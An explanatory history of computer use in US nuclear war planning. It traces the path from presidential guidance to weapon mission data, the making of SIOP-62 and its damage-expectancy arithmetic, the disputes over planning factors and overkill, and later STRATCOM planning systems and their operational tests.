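# Computers in nuclear war planning and the targeting data that reach the weapons

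## From target list to weapon: the steps and the question

The United States has used computers to plan nuclear war since about 1960. These computers store records of possible targets, estimate what a given weapon would do to a given building, help planners match weapons with targets, and prepare the data that missiles and aircraft carry. In what follows, "planning tool" means software that helps select targets, assign weapons, set timing or prepare data, but never commands a weapon.

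US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), headquartered at Offutt Air Force Base near Omaha, Nebraska, writes the war plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) dates the command to 1992; before that, a joint Air Force and Navy staff did the planning. The plan was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) until 2003. Its successor is Operations Plan 8010-12. *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a family of strike plans against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

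### The path of one target

Suppose an adversary keeps nuclear-armed missiles in a concrete bunker at the edge of an air base. Long before any planner considers it, the President has set out in writing what American nuclear weapons are for. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012), a review by the audit office of Congress, reports that the presidential directive then in force named potential adversaries, categories of target and scenarios that called for options prepared in advance. The Secretary of Defense turns the directive into policy for selecting targets and designing attacks. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then adds the detail that military planners need, including damage criteria, which state how badly an attack must damage a target. According to GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), an earlier review, the Secretary's document ran to fewer than twenty pages and the Chairman's annex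 to about 250.

The names of these papers vary by source. Kristensen and colleagues call the Secretary's document the Guidance for the Employment of the Force. In the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) it is an annex to the Contingency Planning Guidance, and a Department of Defense report (2021) uses the name Nuclear Weapons Employment Planning and Posture Guidance. According to that report, the President issued new guidance in April 2019, and the department expected to take until 2022 to finish updating its own guidance and plans. People write the guidance and senior officials approve it, and none of these accounts describes a role for computers at this stage.

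The bunker enters the process as a record in a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains, and computation starts from there. According to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, structural engineers use intelligence about a target's design and materials to build a numerical model of it. Some models are very simple, with a structure that can move in only one way, and others are elaborate codes, depending partly on how important the target is. The engineers calculate how the structure would respond to a wide range of yields (the energy a weapon releases), and the result is a vulnerability number, which goes into the database. A person has to judge how far to simplify the model, and the handbook's only requirement is that it estimate the structure's real behaviour "with reasonable accuracy".

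STRATCOM's planners go through the agency's records and decide which installations they must threaten to meet the objectives in the guidance. They add these to a second database, the National Target Base, which STRATCOM keeps. Software holds the records, and people nominate, vet and select the targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commanders to involve their military lawyers in nuclear targeting, because an attack must aim at a military objective and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) examines ten documents released by STRATCOM, which show the command's lawyers advising senior commanders and targeting staff between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s.

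Planners next choose the aim point, or desired ground zero, which need not be the bunker itself. If a fuel depot is nearby, they may aim one weapon to damage both. They may also move the point away from the centre of a target to spare civilians. The handbook chapter does not say how much of this work software does. Either way, the coordinates later sent to the missile reflect a judgement and cannot be found just by looking up the bunker on a map.

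Planners call the choice of weapon "weaponeering". The computer code Probability of Damage Calculator, which STRATCOM sponsors and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency maintains, does the central calculation. Its inputs include the yield, the height of the explosion and two distances. The first, the radius of damage, is the distance from the explosion at which the target has a 50 per cent chance of suffering at least the specified damage. The second, the circular error probable, measures accuracy and is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons should fall. The calculation leads to damage expectancy, the computed probability that an attack does the required damage to a target.

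Planners do not rely on that figure alone. STRATCOM officials told GAO in 2012 that planners look for the best balance among national guidance, the planning factors for each weapon, the characteristics of the target and their own analysis. The figure itself also depends on judgement. GAO found in 1991 that planners and their support staff tended to estimate conservatively to be sure of meeting the objectives.

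Suppose the planners assign the bunker to a warhead on a land-based missile. They must then schedule the warhead, taking into account how long each force takes to become ready, how long the missile flies and which countries it would cross. They must also avoid fratricide, in which one nuclear explosion disables another warhead on its way to the same target or a nearby one. The Department of Defense's chapter describes operations and intelligence staffs working this out together and changing earlier targeting recommendations where necessary to fit the schedule. Again, it doesn't say how much of the scheduling is automatic. In 1991 the whole cycle, from targets to a final estimate of the damage, took about 18 months.

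The planning and execution data then go to the Joint Staff and the military services for review, and civilian officials in the Pentagon oversee the process. Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely any of them looks at a single bunker. In 2012, the Department of Defense did not give GAO the war plan or the key guidance documents, so the auditors worked largely from briefings and papers that the offices under review had prepared for them.

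Before a missile can use the plan, it has to be converted into mission data, the target, route, timing and fuzing values that the weapon or its carrier holds. Fuzing values govern when or at what height the warhead explodes. Official accounts give the least detail about this step. The handbook chapter goes straight from the planning of forces to the President's decision. The nearest public text is the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a set of rules for software that receives, stores, processes or transmits data to "Target" a nuclear weapon, among other functions. The rules count data files as software. Preparing and loading mission data consists of computing and copying. A person can approve the procedure and the result of a check, but can hardly tell by eye whether a column of guidance values is correct.

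Target data may also be loaded more than once. Kristensen and colleagues note that some countries keep open-ocean coordinates in their missiles during peacetime, so that an accidental launch would end in the sea. Before an attack, such a country would have to replace the ocean values with those for the bunker, which adds another data-handling step between the plan and the launch.

The President gives the final approval and is the only person who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In a crisis, advisers would brief the President on several matters, including how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve the objectives. That estimate presumably rests in part on the calculations used to select the weapon. If so, an error in a planning tool could misdirect the missile and also give the President a wrong estimate.

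### What nuclear surety covers

The measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control have a name of their own, nuclear surety. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines it in nearly the same terms, as safety, security and use control. For the armed forces the foundation is a set of four standards, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) lays down. In plain words, there must be measures to prevent the following:

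1. A weapon in an accident or other incident, or one that an aircraft crew has jettisoned, produces a nuclear explosion.
2. Someone deliberately readies, launches or releases a weapon without proper orders.
3. A weapon becomes ready, launches or leaves its aircraft inadvertently, whether in normal conditions or in plausible abnormal ones.
4. Someone gains access to a weapon or interferes with it, physically or digitally, in a way that could lead to its loss or its unauthorised use.

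To "prevent" an event means, in the instruction's own glossary, to minimise the possibility of it. The glossary disclaims absolute assurance.

The mention of digital means is recent. The older wording of the fourth standard, which the Department of the Air Force's manual reproduces, called only for adequate security. In the Department of Defense's announcement of the change, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording takes effect only after the Defense Department and the services have revised their own rules to match.

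The four standards cover accidents, unauthorised use, inadvertent use and security, but not the choice of target. If the President orders an attack, the crew launches on a valid order, and the warhead explodes over a town several kilometres from the intended bunker because the coordinates were wrong, all four standards have still been met on an ordinary reading. The weapon stayed safe until the order came, nobody stole it, and it launched when it should have.

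The standards seem to govern whether and when a weapon may go off. Where it goes off is a matter for the guidance, the planners, the lawyers and the reviewers. The instruction's definition of surety does include preventing any "degradation of weapon effectiveness", and a warhead that lands on the wrong place is surely not effective, but that phrase appears in the glossary and not in the standards. One could also call a launch at that town unauthorised, but the glossary ties deliberate unauthorised use to intentional or malevolent acts, and an honest mistake in a database is neither.

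The Air Force manual complicates this division slightly. Its criteria come from the four standards, but "Target" is first in its list of functions that bring software under the rules. Much therefore depends on how the manual treats software that handles targeting data but no critical signals (actions or messages that help ready a weapon or make it safe), and on when it requires a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, its strictest form of independent review.

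### Supplying data and commanding a weapon

A planning tool produces a list, a number or a file, which a weapon uses later, if ever, after people have had a chance to look at it. Unlike software that commands a weapon, the tool cannot arm or launch a missile by running wrongly or at the wrong moment.

Planning tools differ, however, in how much they leave to human judgement. The Probability of Damage Calculator gives a planner a probability, which the planner may overrule, so a person has a chance to catch an error before it does any harm. A program that converts an aim point into guidance values produces numbers that the missile will use unchanged, so an error in them can be caught only by a check, if there is one.

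It also matters which kind of error has occurred. The data in the weapon may not match what the planners specified, which is a failure of fidelity to the plan. Independently of that, what the planners specified may be false or not what the authorities wanted, which is a failure of the plan's correctness.

Fidelity fails if the planners put the aim point for the bunker at 52.31 degrees north and a conversion program delivers 52.37. Everyone's decisions were sound, but the warhead lands almost seven kilometres too far north. Correctness fails if the adversary moved the missiles out last spring and now shelters refugees in the bunker, but the intelligence record still lists missiles. Every program copies the aim point perfectly, and the weapon hits the bunker as planned.

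A second program could catch the slip from 52.31 to 52.37 by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Comparing files would not reveal the refugees, because all the files agree, so somebody has to look at the bunker again. A new photograph would still not show whether the plan is what the authorities wanted. For that, the Pentagon has relied on discussion. Officials told GAO in 1991 that they talked through possible changes to the Secretary's guidance with the planning staff beforehand to avoid any misinterpretation. A software test may be most of what fidelity requires, but it is not obvious what one could add to these discussions.

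The question is how much scrutiny a planning tool needs when it only supplies data. Such tools cannot launch anything, and several layers of people stand between them and the weapon, which is an argument for less scrutiny. But those people are often given a vulnerability number or an offset aim point that they could not work out themselves, and a wrong coordinate looks just like a right one.

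## The first computer-assisted war plan, 1960 to 1964

Until 1960 each American commander who held nuclear weapons planned his own strikes. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, about half of the scheduled targets in March 1960 belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. The rest belonged to other commanders, chiefly in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific, and commanders often wanted the same target. The Joint Chiefs tried to keep the plans from conflicting through worldwide conferences and coordination centres in England and Hawaii, but by their own account this did not work well enough. The Navy's new Polaris missile submarines made the problem more pressing.

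On 16 August 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates ordered the creation of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff. U.S. Strategic Command describes this as a compromise in which the staff would write the war plan but control no forces. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Air Force planner Glenn Kent recalls proposing much the same thing, so that the services could have a single plan without first fighting over who commanded Polaris.

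Gates put the staff at SAC's headquarters at Offutt because of SAC's expertise and its "computer abilities," according to a later staff history released by the Department of Defense. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, became the director, with a Navy vice admiral as his deputy. The Air Force also supplied 146 of the 200 staff members in November 1960, by the count that Navy officer Paul Blackburn (1960) gave his superiors in *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*.

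The staff finished its first plan, SIOP-62 (fiscal year 1962), in about four months. The planners cut a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets down to 3,729 installations. These could be covered by 1,060 aim points because many stood close together, though other documents give slightly different totals. The Joint Chiefs and Gates approved the plan on 2 December 1960, and it took effect in April 1961. At full strength, the force would carry 3,267 weapons.

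### Which tasks ran on computers

Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) is the fullest public account of the staff's methods. It covers SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, but it is also evidence of how the staff prepared SIOP-62, because representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the methods had hardly changed.

The staff began with an inventory of about 12,000 installations in the Soviet bloc and China, and kept a file of the strategically significant ones on computer tape. To weigh the targets' importance for SIOP-62, it then divided about five million points among them, according to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), by the White House aide Carl Kaysen. A computer could add up the points, but the staff had to judge whether a bomber base deserved more of them than a steelworks.

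Next, the staff used a computer to group neighbouring installations into "target islands" and to find the smallest number of aim points that would do the required damage. In a city, one aim point probably covered several munitions factories, steelworks or railway yards, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

Planners seem to have matched weapons to aim points largely by hand. A planner picked a sortie (the mission of one aircraft or missile) and an aim point from the priority list, studied the enemy's defences and laid out a preliminary route. He then applied the factors that lowered the chance of arrival. If the chance was too low, he tried to improve the flight, and if that failed he tried another sortie. SIOP-63 drew on more than 1,700 aircraft, and one aircraft could have different targets under different attack options. The staff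 worked longer days to get through the work.

The staff then put each sortie on machine-readable cards and sent the cards to the commands, which worked out detailed flight plans from take-off to landing. When the commands returned the data, the staff checked them and used a computer to resolve conflicts in time over target to prevent fratricide. The staff then prepared a timing sheet for every sortie.

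Planners assessed the expected damage continually while they assigned weapons, but the history does not mention what they used to do this. Computer programs for such work did exist. CIA's *Developments in Air Targeting* describes how analysts fed lists of explosion points from one computer model, the Air Battle Model, into another, the Damage Assessment Model, to calculate damage and radiation.

The history also does not name a computer. SAC's IBM 704 is the most likely candidate. BRL's *IBM 704* (1961), an entry in an Army laboratory's survey of computers, lists the machine's uses at Offutt, including target analysis, planned damage assessment, the determination of optimum aiming points and war gaming. These closely match the staff's tasks, although the entry does not mention the SIOP. SAC inaugurated a newer IBM 7090 in 1962, according to a caption at the film archive CriticalPast, but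 the caption does not connect that machine with the war plan either.

President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, doubted that the computing mattered much. In early November 1960, he and two colleagues attended briefings at which the staff stressed how objective the procedure was and how much of it ran on machines. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reports that the procedure involved so many successive steps of judgement that the points system, and the calculations based on it, seemed to the visitors "of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two very important aspects of the plan by machine and then redone them by judgement, so in effect it did not use the machine results. The declassified text does not identify these aspects.

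Kistiakowsky also thought that some uses of the machines might be unsound, and he wanted the staff to bring in the most competent people available. He believed such errors had no grave consequences as long as the plan used the whole alert force, because there were weapons to spare. They would matter once the staff planned for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack, because inefficient assignments could then produce false "evidence" that the country had too few weapons. He nevertheless recommended putting the plan into effect. According to the Strategic Air Command history, Power replied that the report reflected incomplete familiarity with the staff's procedures. The Atlantic command's representative on the staff essentially agreed with Kistiakowsky.

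### Damage expectancy

For SIOP-62 the President had approved a minimum assurance of 75 per cent that a weapon would reach each bomb release line, the point at which it leaves the aircraft. Arrival is not yet damage, however. The guidance for SIOP-63 prescribed a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to aboveground facilities at bomber bases, to known missile sites and to several other kinds of nuclear target. Damage expectancy, in the history's glossary, takes in weapons effects and all operational factors, including survival before launch. As a formula:

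damage expectancy = survival before launch × reliability × penetration × probability of damage

Survival before launch is the probability that the missile or aircraft outlasts an enemy attack on its base. Reliability is the probability that it launches and flies as planned and that its weapon detonates. In the glossary, reliability is itself a product of separate figures for these three steps. Penetration is the probability of getting past the enemy's defences. The last term is the probability that a weapon does the required damage once it has arrived and exploded. These probabilities can be multiplied because each applies only if all the earlier steps succeed.

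Suppose, with invented values, that survival is 0.90, reliability 0.85, penetration 0.90 and the probability of damage 0.90. One weapon then has a damage expectancy of 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.62, so it fails about 38 times in 100. If a second weapon fails independently of the first, both fail in 0.38 × 0.38 of cases, or about 14 in 100. If reliability is 0.90 instead of 0.85, one weapon's damage expectancy rises to about 0.66.

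| Weapons on the aim point | Reliability 0.85 | Reliability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 98.6% |

A planner who follows the rule therefore needs three weapons at the higher reliability to reach a goal of 95 per cent, and four at the lower, because three would fall half a percentage point short.

SIOP-64 had such a goal. The Joint Staff completed a review of the plan's guidance in June 1964, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018). The guidance called for a damage expectancy of 95 per cent against the highest-priority nuclear threat targets and 90 per cent against the rest. Damage expectancy at any single aim point was not to exceed 95 per cent, except for the highest-priority targets. In the example, three weapons are enough for 90 per cent at either reliability,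 and 95 per cent requires a fourth only if reliability is 0.85. The Joint Staff accepted that the numbers of weapons might not be economical and asked for more specific instructions. It is unclear why the drafters thought 95 per cent was necessary.

The table's figures also hold only if the weapons fail independently. Suppose all four are at one base, which has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an enemy attack intact. If it survives, the four together achieve the damage 99 per cent of the time, so the overall probability is 89 per cent. Adding weapons at that base cannot raise it above 90 per cent. The SIOP-62 planners guarded against this by "cross-targeting", assigning different kinds of weapon from different bases to the same target.

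### Factors decided in committee

Once the factors are known, the multiplication is easy. The hard part was agreeing on the factors, and for SIOP-63 the staff did much of this in a Policy Committee on which the commands and services had representatives. Where they disagreed, Power decided. He was also SAC's commander, so he ruled on disputes to which his own command was a party. The Strategic Air Command history lists the disputes, among them these:

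| Factor | SAC's representative | Other positions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads that fail to explode | 5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Bombs that fail to explode | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Accuracy of certain all-weather aircraft (circular error probable) | at least 3,000 feet | as little as 600 feet | each command's own figure |
| Losses to unknown defences | 1% per 100 nautical miles | no allowance | 1% per 200 nautical miles, at most 10% |
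| Losses to unknown hazards in low-level flight | 1% per 100 nautical miles | no allowance | no allowance |

The table shows that Power didn't simply side with his own command, but some of his rulings could still decide how many weapons a target received. On a route with 1,000 nautical miles of unknown defences and no other losses, SAC's factor gives a penetration of 0.90 and Power's compromise gives 0.95. In the example above, with reliability at 0.85, the target needs four weapons at the lower figure and three at the higher.

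The staff often had no evidence that could settle such disputes. They also argued over a factor for bad weather and darkness, which the Atlantic command wanted to drop. Power acknowledged that nobody could prove who was right, and he thought it better to err on the side of pessimism about American capabilities. The Joint Chiefs then required the factor, and Power kept the SIOP-62 method of applying it. Such pessimism puts more weapons on each target, and if they perform better than expected, the target country and its neighbours suffer the excess damage.

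### Objections from the Navy and the White House

Navy officers made that complaint from the start. In his memorandum of November 1960, Blackburn wrote that the staff had interpreted its guidance as requiring up to 97 per cent assurance for some 200 aim points. He calculated that, by the plan's standards, repeating the damage at Hiroshima would take a weapon of 300 to 500 kilotons, compared with about 20 for the actual bomb. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) gives a similar comparison for Nagasaki. The United States had bombed that city with 22 kilotons, while the SIOP-62 criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons against a city like it.

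In 1961 the Atlantic and Pacific representatives criticised the plan again. They objected that it covered too many targets, was too destructive, underestimated the effects of weapons and assumed that enemy forces would do well and American forces badly. The Atlantic representative asked for the smallest target list that would suffice and for a fuller count of overlapping effects from weapons on neighbouring aim points. He also wanted the staff to seek to neutralise enemy forces instead of destroying them completely. Power told the Joint Chiefs that the existing guidance was adequate for the next plan, that the staff would review its planning factors in the light of experience, and that it had already made improvements.

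Both sides had interests at stake. Burr (2007), in *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories*, quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, who became Power's deputy in January 1962, as later saying that SAC favoured overkill because it created a need for more forces and a larger budget. In the memorandum, Blackburn argued for recruiting the Army as the Navy's ally and pointed out what high damage criteria would mean for Army budgets. But the objection to the arithmetic does not depend on either motive. At the average delivery assurance of 56.8 per cent that Kaysen reports for SIOP-62 weapons, two independent weapons meet the 75 per cent minimum at an aim point, while reaching 97 per cent takes five.

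War gaming could have tested some of these claims. In December 1960 Power ordered two games of SIOP-62, a computer simulation and a hand game between opposing teams. In August 1961 the staff received the results of a separate Navy simulation. Power considered its conclusions invalid because its assumptions were unrealistic. He also complained that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the war plan, though the Navy was confident that it had compromised nothing. Power stopped the staff's hand games, had the material destroyed and asked the Joint Chiefs to halt other commands' games that involved SAC forces.

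The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans, but they let commanders evaluate the parts that directly concerned them. The secrecy concern may have been genuine, but the ban also removed outsiders who could have tested the assumptions. The staff completed only one part of its own evaluation, a computer study of weapons lost before launch. The staff found that enemy action was the largest cause of these losses and urged caution about putting specific figures on them.

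Kaysen, a Harvard economist on temporary duty at the White House, wrote his objections in September 1961, when a crisis over Berlin had made war seem possible. He asked whether a plan that at full strength was expected to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population could be the right next step after a lost ground battle. He also worried that officials might be reluctant to admit that an alarm was false, because bombers that had taken off and returned would need about eight hours before they could fly again.

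In his memorandum, Kaysen called the planning factors used in the calculations "highly uncertain quantities". He warned that the averages could be much too high in some circumstances and much too low in others. He concluded that the damage estimates, however refined, did not deserve great confidence, and that the evaluation should have presented a range of outcomes.

The military defended the plan in a briefing to Kennedy eight days later. The planners had designed it to be executed as a whole, with later strikes relying on the results of earlier ones. The Joint Chiefs argued that leaving out a category of targets would carry grave risks, and that there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly after the order to execute it. SIOP-63 addressed part of the criticism with five attack options and provisions for sparing individual countries. It took eight months to prepare, twice as long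 as SIOP-62. As far as the declassified history shows, it did not give a range of outcomes for each damage estimate.

### Errors that correct arithmetic leaves in place

Kaysen's memorandum and the briefing to Kennedy both confirm that SIOP-62 contained no specific factor for American bases that the enemy might destroy first. A programmer could have checked every multiplication in the plan without noticing the omission. The planners relied on cross-targeting to make up for it. If survival is left out of the earlier example, three weapons appear to give 97 per cent. If only half of the weapons survive to launch, the same three give 72 per cent.

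The Joint Chiefs wanted the factor included in the calculation for SIOP-63, but the available figures came from an old intelligence estimate, and members of the staff questioned using them. Power decided to use them and to revise them when a new estimate arrived. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed either the earlier omission of the factor or the doubts about these figures.

The fallout calculation had a different fault. It was inconsistent with the way the staff had assigned weapons. The Joint Chiefs had limited radiation at certain monitoring points to protect friendly and neutral countries. In SIOP-62 the staff calculated the dose as if only one weapon, the largest assigned, exploded at each aim point. But it had assigned several weapons to many aim points because it expected some to fail. In the four-weapon example, an average of 2.75 weapons would arrive and explode.

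The guidance for SIOP-63 required the staff to count the accumulating dose. Using this better model, the planners found and reported that the dose exceeded the limits in some places. Changing yields, burst heights and delivery vehicles did not fully solve the problem. In June 1962 the Joint Chiefs approved the plan anyway, told the staff to keep trying and ordered a review of the limits. The calculation still left out enemy weapons exploding near the monitoring points.

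Planners based their damage models on blast and left out the further devastation from fire, especially in cities, according to the National Security Archive, which cites Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004). In early 1961 the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands all asked for damage criteria that included fire and radiation, which they expected to reduce the number of weapons per target. The staff's history records the request and Power's general view that the guidance was sufficient, but gives no technical reason for leaving fire out. Planners may have been influenced by the fact that fire damage is harder to tabulate than blast damage, because it depends on the weather and on what there is to burn.

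Leaving out fire could change the plan a good deal. In a hypothetical factory district, blast alone has a 0.60 probability of doing the required damage, and blast and fire together have a 0.95 probability. With the other values as before, a 90 per cent goal takes five weapons if the planner counts only blast, and three if he also counts fire. The calculation would have understated the destruction at every such target and made the force look too small for its task. A second program that used the same blast tables would have repeated the error.

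Calculation also could not determine whether the guidance itself was right. The Marine Corps commandant complained that SIOP-62 listed the communist countries together, without distinguishing those at war with the United States from those that were not. Eisenhower had approved the mix of military and urban targets and the 75 per cent minimum in February 1960, and Kistiakowsky confirmed that the staff was following its directives. According to Burr, when Eisenhower received his first report on the plan, he said that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

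## Planning systems in Omaha since the 1970s

The war plan took longer to prepare as it grew. The planning cycle lengthened from about four months for SIOP-62 to between 15 and 18 months by the mid-1970s, according to the Strategic Air Command volume on the staff's history from 1975 to 1978.

By then, computers did virtually all of the calculations. The staff built its target list from records of installations maintained in a system called PACER. Another system, STAMPS, supported target development, missile planning and analysis of the plan. Aircraft planning moved to a separate Honeywell machine. People had to physically carry output from one computer to the next, and the specialists who ran the machines thought a single system could save that labour. Planners at terminals also competed for capacity with long background jobs, and resolving these conflicts took a good deal of human intervention.

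Fifteen months before a plan took effect, the commands had to say which forces they would contribute. Forces and targets kept changing in the meantime, so since fiscal year 1967 the staff had revised the plan every six months, with smaller changes in between, according to the Strategic Air Command volume for 1972–73. The staff often worked on several revisions at once. With SIOP-5, which took effect in January 1976, it switched to revisions meant to last a year and relied on interim changes to keep them current.

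New policy took a long time to become a war plan under this process. President Nixon approved a more flexible framework for nuclear planning in January 1974, and the Joint Chiefs sent detailed guidance to Omaha that July. The first plan based on it took effect almost two years after the President's decision. Changes proposed by Omaha were also slow to reach the plan. When the staff's director, General Russell Dougherty, suggested changes to the guidance in September 1976, it was already too late to include them in the plan due in October 1977.

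### The reviews of 1989 to 1991

Civilians in the Pentagon had written targeting guidance for years without seeing much of the plan that came out of it. In 1989 Franklin Miller, head of the Pentagon's office for strategic forces policy, began a review with the backing of Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. His team set out to compare the guidance with the actual targets. Most public information about the result comes from participants' later recollections, so the numbers deserve some caution.

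Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that to defeat a Soviet tank army, the planners had assigned weapons to the army itself, the factory that made its tanks, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed ore for the mill, and the mine that the ore came from. They had also assigned several hundred weapons to Moscow and its surroundings. The team concluded that fewer than 6,000 weapons would satisfy the guidance, far below the number then assigned.

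General Lee Butler took command of SAC and the planning staff in January 1991. He went through the target list himself. In a 1998 speech in Washington, he said he had been responsible for war plans with more than 12,000 targets, many of which would have been struck repeatedly, some to an absurd degree. By then he was campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons, which may have led him to use stronger language. But Miller, who did not share that aim, had also found far more weapons in the plan than the guidance required.

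Nearly three decades of computer processing had not exposed this excess, partly because every entry in the tank example makes sense by itself. The factory makes tanks, the mill supplies steel, and a program that calculates damage expectancy for each will return a correct figure. The excess appears only when somebody reads the entries together and asks whether destroying the mine adds anything once the army and the factory are gone.

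The staff's own tests were also unlikely to reveal it. Each revision went through extensive analysis near the end of its cycle and war gaming soon after it took effect. According to Strategic Air Command, the games tended to show that the plans could achieve the objectives in the guidance. A plan with twice as many weapons as it needed would pass such a test more easily than one with just enough. In 1972 the staff had set up a group under its director to provide independent analysis, free of "parochial bias", but the group still belonged to the organisation that wrote the plan. By Kaplan's account, the planners started from the weapons they had and found targets for them, so nobody routinely calculated how many weapons the guidance required.

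The planners' defence was that they were following their guidance. This has some merit. The guidance set the categories of target and the required damage, and officers in Omaha had no authority to lower either. Dougherty, as director, asked for changes in 1976 but did not get them in time. But guidance to defeat a tank army does not obviously call for an attack on a mine. Somebody in Omaha had to infer that it did, and the planners' habit of estimating conservatively may have encouraged that inference. The defence explains how the excess arose without anyone breaking a rule, but it does not show that the civilians who wrote the guidance wanted the result.

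### From a rebuilt plan to a "Living SIOP"

Butler became the first commander of STRATCOM in 1992, and that autumn the command began a ground-up review of its planning software. The Strategic War Planning System comprised the software, databases and computers that produced the SIOP. It dated from the 1960s and had grown to about 20 million lines of code, running mainly on an IBM mainframe with 24 separate databases. The command turned the review's conclusions into a requirements document (USSTRATCOM, 1994), since released with many figures blacked out.

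The central idea was a "Living SIOP", which planners would update according to what had changed instead of rebuilding it on a fixed schedule. They would make small changes to the target list as routine maintenance, revise the plan after a large change in forces, and begin a full planning cycle when new national guidance arrived.

Part of the saving was to come from what the document calls a stable nucleus, the many pairings of weapon and target that had hardly changed from one plan to the next. Planners would carry these over without planning them again. This is sensible if the pairings are sound, and Butler's review had recently given people a reason to look at them. But a pairing that was a mistake, or has become one, can survive for years because nothing in the process requires anyone to reconsider it.

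The other new element was adaptive planning, the improvised preparation of small nuclear options during a crisis. Cold War planners had mostly prepared options in advance against a known adversary. STRATCOM now expected to plan against mobile targets and new nuclear states anywhere in the world, with last-minute changes in guidance. Where practicable, it wanted tools with rules that planners could change themselves, instead of guidance written permanently into the code.

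*Strategic War Planning System (SWPS)*, the fiscal year 1998 report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), lists the goals of cutting the time to develop and implement the SIOP from 18 months to 6 and producing limited options in as little as 24 hours. Duncan (1996), in *J5 Warfighting Vision*, a STRATCOM briefing paper for industry, promised the same two-thirds reduction. An undated programme description posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the only intermediate result, a reduction from 18 months to 15.

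| Planning task | Time | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan, 1975–78 | 15–18 months | Recorded practice | Strategic Air Command |
| Full plan, 1991 | About 18 months | Recorded practice | GAO |
| Full plan, during modernisation | 15 months | Reported result | FAS |
| Full plan, after modernisation | 6 months | Objective | DOT&E |
| Limited option | As little as 24 hours | Objective | DOT&E |

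The table's times for full and adaptive plans are not directly comparable. USSTRATCOM measures the time for a full plan from final national guidance until the data are ready to load on the weapons, but it measures the time for an adaptive plan only until planners have finished it. Approval, transmission to the forces and the work of the units that operate the weapons come afterwards, so a "24-hour" option could take considerably longer to reach a missile.

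It is unclear whether STRATCOM achieved the six-month plan. The testing office's reports on the successor system for fiscal years 2007, 2009 and 2012 do not include the time needed to build a full plan.

### What the testers measured

The testing office's account of the missile-planning software is the closest thing to a published test of accuracy. In July 1997 Air Force testers tried the software in an actual planning process. They judged it mainly on planning time and the percentage of "field aborts", cases in which a weapon's fire-control system rejects the planning data as infeasible. DOT&E gives no percentages but reports no major problems, and users thought the software much better than what it replaced. The testers found weaknesses in document production, complexity and "error abatement", which the report does not define.

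A low rate of field aborts is good evidence that the missile can use the data, but much weaker evidence that the data are correct. A missile can usually fly just as well to an aim point several kilometres from the intended one, and its fire-control system would not reject the data because of that error. The testers may also have compared the output with the planners' intended coordinates, but the published account does not mention it.

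In the 2000s STRATCOM absorbed the Strategic War Planning System into the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN), which has two main parts. The older system, now called the Mission Planning and Analysis System, produces the nuclear plans. The other part is a collaboration network that lets staffs at different commands work on a crisis plan together and prepare briefings for senior officials. Most of the published criticism concerns the collaboration network, so it is not a judgment on nuclear targeting data.

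DOT&E's *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)* for fiscal year 2007 describes two new releases of the nuclear planning software as adequate, with no significant operational issues, but the collaboration network failed. With only a tenth of the intended users logged on, it often took 30 to 60 seconds to respond, although the goal was under five seconds. Some critical planning data disappeared during routine handling. DOT&E thought more thorough testing by the developers could have caught most of the faults before the operational trial.

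A September 2008 test of both parts found those problems resolved, according to the fiscal 2009 edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)*. The test also found potentially significant security vulnerabilities, but the public report does not identify which part contained them. After reviewing a plan to reduce the security risk, the official responsible for accepting it let the system operate. The Pentagon approved full deployment in April 2009.

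By 2012 the collaboration network had a second version, which DOT&E's *ISPAN* rated effective but not suitable, meaning that users could plan with it but it fell short in areas such as training, documentation and control of system changes. The system met its overall reliability requirement in the test, despite a 48-minute outage that began when a maintenance contractor accidentally disconnected it. The testers also found two security weaknesses in Category I, the most serious class. DOT&E called for prompt action on both, and the Air Force approved full deployment that October.

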